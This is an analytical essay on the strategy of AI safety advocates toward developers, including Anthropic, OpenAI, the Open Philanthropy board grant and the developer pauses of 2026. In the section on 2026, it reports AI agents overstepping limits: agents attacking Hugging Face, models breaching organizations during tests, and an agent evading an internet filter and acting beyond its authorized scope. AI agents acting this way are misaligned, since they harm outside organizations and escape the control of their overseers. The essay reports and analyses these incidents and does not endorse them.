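Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company set out to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. In a follow-up essay, he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

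Advocates of cooperation also worry that public shaming mostly slows companies whose staff care about safety, which may give the lead to less careful ones. In an invented example, suppose a careful developer would build a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If advocates stopped it, a careless rival would build one four years later, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if safety research made no progress in the meantime. Stopping the careful developer would reduce the risk only if each year of research cut the rival's risk by about 10% or more (30% × 0.9⁴ is just under 20%). If the rival were only one year behind, that year's research would have to cut the risk by more than a third.

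Finally, advocates who are hostile to developers could lose access to models and the goodwill of AI researchers who might otherwise move into safety work. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made a similar argument about the "tech right", the technology investors and officials around President Trump. He warned that if safety advocates helped to drive this group out, populists who understood the technology less would probably replace it.

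The 2026 elections support part of Leicht's analysis. He expected the AI industry's political spending to be less effective than the cryptocurrency industry's because voters would care more about AI than about cryptocurrency, and the AI industry's committees did retreat from most contested races. But by November Congress was considering terms more favorable to safety advocates, so the backlash has not yet hurt them in the way he feared.

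### The case against cooperation

Opponents reply that safety advocates have helped speed up the race. Their main example is the group around Dario Amodei that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They call its members *moderate accelerationists*, meaning people who cared about safety but whose decisions brought powerful AI closer.

Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. He planned to build the model quickly, hold back its release and use the lead to work on safety. OpenAI instead offered outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and researchers at Meta and in China became more interested in them.

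The table gives three reasons that members of this group or their colleagues offered for moving quickly, with the critics' replies.

| Reason for moving quickly | Critics' reply |
|---|---|
| Someone else would soon have built such models anyway | Google's leaders and most investors held back until ChatGPT appeared |
| A lead would give researchers time to make the models safe | Publications and product launches showed competitors what to copy |
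| Waiting would let chips improve, so later progress would be more sudden | The race itself led companies to design and make more chips |

Defenders of Anthropic answer that if safety-minded people had stayed away, companies with no interest in AI risk would have developed the same technology a few years later. They prefer an early start and gradual progress, because researchers can learn from each generation of models. They also argue that one more engineer at a large company hardly affects the pace of development but may do a lot for safety.

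The two sides disagree most about whether safety methods developed on current models will work on much more powerful ones. If they will, time spent with current models is valuable. Otherwise, building those models early mainly left less time to find another approach. The incidents of 2026 show that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could yet reliably control its agents during testing, but they don't settle this disagreement.

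In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is racing toward both better safety practices and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and draws its rivals into both races. He considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can lead a race to the top from second place, which weakens the argument that Anthropic needs the most capable models.

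Employment and funding can also keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

Agreements that discourage insiders from revealing problems make their silence less informative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. If insiders would reveal such a problem 80% of the time, their silence lowers the outsider's estimate to 8%. If contracts or loyalty reduce that rate to 20%, their silence lowers the estimate only to 26%.

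Critics also accuse advocates of loyalty to a favored company. In their account, the safety community backed DeepMind, lost confidence in it and backed OpenAI, then lost confidence in OpenAI and backed Anthropic. Each change added a competitor to the race. Some wealthy supporters of safety work also invested in Anthropic, which gave them a financial reason to think well of it.

Anthropic has sometimes justified its supporters' trust even when doing so hurt the company. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Because the refusal hurt Anthropic, it is credible evidence of the company's commitments, though more of its views on military use than of whether it would slow down. OpenAI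 and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging them to resist.

### A $30 million partnership

In 2017, Open Philanthropy made an unusually direct attempt to gain influence inside a developer. It recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

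Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage policy analysis and work on *alignment* (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it, but thought disagreements might arise later.

People at the two organizations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. These relationships probably gave Open Philanthropy better information about OpenAI, but made impartial judgment of the company harder.

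Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the main benefit OpenAI got from its deal with Open Philanthropy was approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have valued the public support of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI would have existed without it, and would probably have raised its next funding round and created its for-profit arm sooner. Critics reply that without the grant OpenAI might have had less money or accepted worse terms, and so made slower progress.

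The grant's effect depended on how much other money OpenAI had. Suppose, for illustration, that each $1 million pays for an experiment with a 1% chance of a breakthrough that attracts large investors. Another $30 million would raise a laboratory's chance of at least one breakthrough from 95% to 96% if it already had $300 million, but from 63% to 73% if it had $100 million. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations, so the second case is closer to the truth. The grant may therefore have mattered more than its share of the pledges suggests.

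People outside OpenAI and Open Philanthropy know little about what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, Karnofsky was one of only four remaining directors OpenAI listed. He was still on the board when OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019. Defenders say that he got other leaders to spend time on safety and that the seat led to improvements, but that confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from describing them. Open Philanthropy planned yearly reviews and a more thorough one after three years, but it doesn't appear to have published the results.

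### The board crisis of November 2023

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, apparently because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that September. Many observers saw her as his successor, though the terms on the 2017 grant page gave a board seat only to Karnofsky.

In October 2023, Toner and two co-authors published a paper on costly signals in AI that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot. Altman reproached her for it. On 17 November, four of the six directors, including Toner, fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

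It isn't clear how far safety motivated the directors. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that they had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Both accounts may be partly right, since directors can't oversee safety if they don't trust what the chief executive tells them.

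If Toner owed her seat to the earlier partnership, the grant helped give safety advocates enough votes to remove Altman six years later. But they had too little support among employees and investors to keep him out. Firing the CEO, their main sanction, also threatened the whole company. OpenAI's safety committee can delay individual models, which is a more usable power.

Karnofsky has since accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. Open Philanthropy's test for renewing the grant was whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. The public evidence doesn't show that the grant passed that test, though it may have had confidential benefits. The bargain had the same weakness as OpenAI's restructuring deal, because the company kept the money and most of the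 approval after the advocates had lost their influence.

### What slowed developers in 2026?

Several developers called for restraint or paused some of their work in the second half of 2026. Cooperation with safety advocates, public pressure, incidents and commercial interest could each have contributed.

| Date | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | The world may one day need to slow AI development |
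| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training | The attack on Hugging Face and the need for stronger safeguards |
| August | Anthropic reports pausing some training and outside tests | The need to improve alignment and security |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and promises embedded evaluators | Safety work is falling behind |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models | An agent evaded restrictions on internet access |

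Employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, all from companies building the most capable models.

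OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents were behind the attack, so the attack probably increased support for the letter. But it doesn't fully explain why more than a thousand people at competing companies agreed on a request so quickly. Many safety-minded people had joined those companies over the years, which probably made agreement easier. This is evidence that safety advocates can have influence from inside the companies.

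OpenAI's endorsement of the letter is less informative. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". It named no date or threshold, so endorsing the letter required no immediate sacrifice.

Incidents best explain the training pauses. Two days after the letter appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

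Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It took these steps six months after dropping its broader pledge to pause, so that pledge would have been a poor guide to what the company did.

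OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got past an internet filter on the 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. Giving up a launch is stronger evidence of commitment to safety than signing a letter. But releasing a model that might attack other companies would have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, so its commercial interest may also have favored delay.

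Public pressure probably mattered more by September, when OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry and a federal investigation. It is a weaker explanation for the first pause, because OpenAI had an immediate technical reason to stop and find out how its agents had escaped.

Amodei wrote in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. He attributed this view to AI's growing role in building better AI and to the incident involving Hugging Face, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among developers in democracies, and eventually agreements with authoritarian governments.

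The timing also suited Anthropic commercially. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company was preparing for a possible share offering, and some critics read the essay as marketing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, points out that a common slowdown might preserve Anthropic and OpenAI's large lead over other developers. But telling investors that its main product should improve more slowly also risked making Anthropic's shares harder to sell.

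Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only the first of his three steps without waiting for others. Both a sincere company that feared losing ground and an insincere one that expected no agreement would do this. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The essay would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's aims if the company now slowed down measurably without an agreement.

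Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic promised these evaluators access like an employee's. The evaluators could report incidents and would examine models during training. Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same.

This is the best example from 2026 of a race to the top, because OpenAI publicly adopted a specific safety practice that its rival Anthropic had proposed. But the attack had already embarrassed OpenAI, so it had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny. Two participants in an online debate had estimated the chance that Anthropic could bring OpenAI and Google into a meaningful coordination effort, one at about 10% and the other at 1–2%. By late 2026, OpenAI had agreed to the evaluators, but the companies had announced no common limit on the pace of development.

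Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, sets out principles for legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary actions. Zvi reports that Amodei presents five elements as a minimum for an effective law and opposes broad federal pre-emption. By the test suggested earlier, this is some evidence of sincerity.

### Do radical critics help moderate ones?

Some activists say that advocates who oppose developers outright make those who cooperate look reasonable. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*. The effect can also be negative, if the radicals discredit the whole movement.

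The best experimental evidence comes from two online experiments with 2,772 participants, which Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022. One was about animal rights, and the other, which was preregistered, was about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics varied.

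Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, so participants identified with them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

A British survey suggests that the effect also occurs outside experiments, though it may be small. Researchers questioned 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, so it can't show that the protest caused the whole increase.

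These results don't justify illegal tactics against AI developers. In other experiments, Feinberg and Willer found that extreme protests reduce support for the protesters. An attack on a laboratory could also hurt people, and companies could use it as a reason to admit fewer outsiders. The studies measured public support, but a developer may ignore a popular group that has nothing the developer needs.

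Lawful opponents can also help moderates by making the alternative to a compromise worse for developers. Companies may have accepted California's SB 53 partly because they feared the return of the stricter SB 1047. Such a threat can give moderates bargaining power even if the public doesn't find them more likable, but only if the stricter bill has a real chance of passing.

### Can different groups divide the work?

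People who work with developers and people who oppose them can help each other. OpenAI's safety committee had the authority to ask for delays, and Musk's lawsuit made the committee's requests public, though Musk and the committee hadn't planned to help each other.

Dividing the work between insiders and outsiders also has disadvantages. Insiders may lose access when outsiders attack their employer, and some regard public criticism of developers as breaking a truce within the movement. Developers may quote respected insiders to argue against a stricter bill that outsiders support. If both groups depend on a funder that owns shares in a developer, the outsiders may not be independent.

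Insiders can protect their independence by deciding in advance what would make them resign, and by refusing contracts that would stop them from explaining why they left. An insider can also become an outside critic, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Alberto credits Coxon's resignation with bringing concern about AI safety into the mainstream just before Amodei published his essay. But an insider can use a resignation only once, and the company loses someone who cared about safety.

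The best division of effort between working with developers and opposing them has probably changed since 2017. In 2018, Karnofsky was one of four directors of a small nonprofit, while Christiano is now one of 11 on the board of the nonprofit that oversees a much larger company. A single insider has less influence over OpenAI than before, and outsiders have gained ways to affect it through state laws, court cases and elections. This favors putting more of any additional effort into outside pressure, though some people still need to work inside to understand the systems.

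Embedded evaluators could combine some advantages of both approaches, since they would see what employees see without depending on the developer for their careers. For that to work, someone else should pay them, and they should be free to report serious problems to a regulator without the developer's permission.
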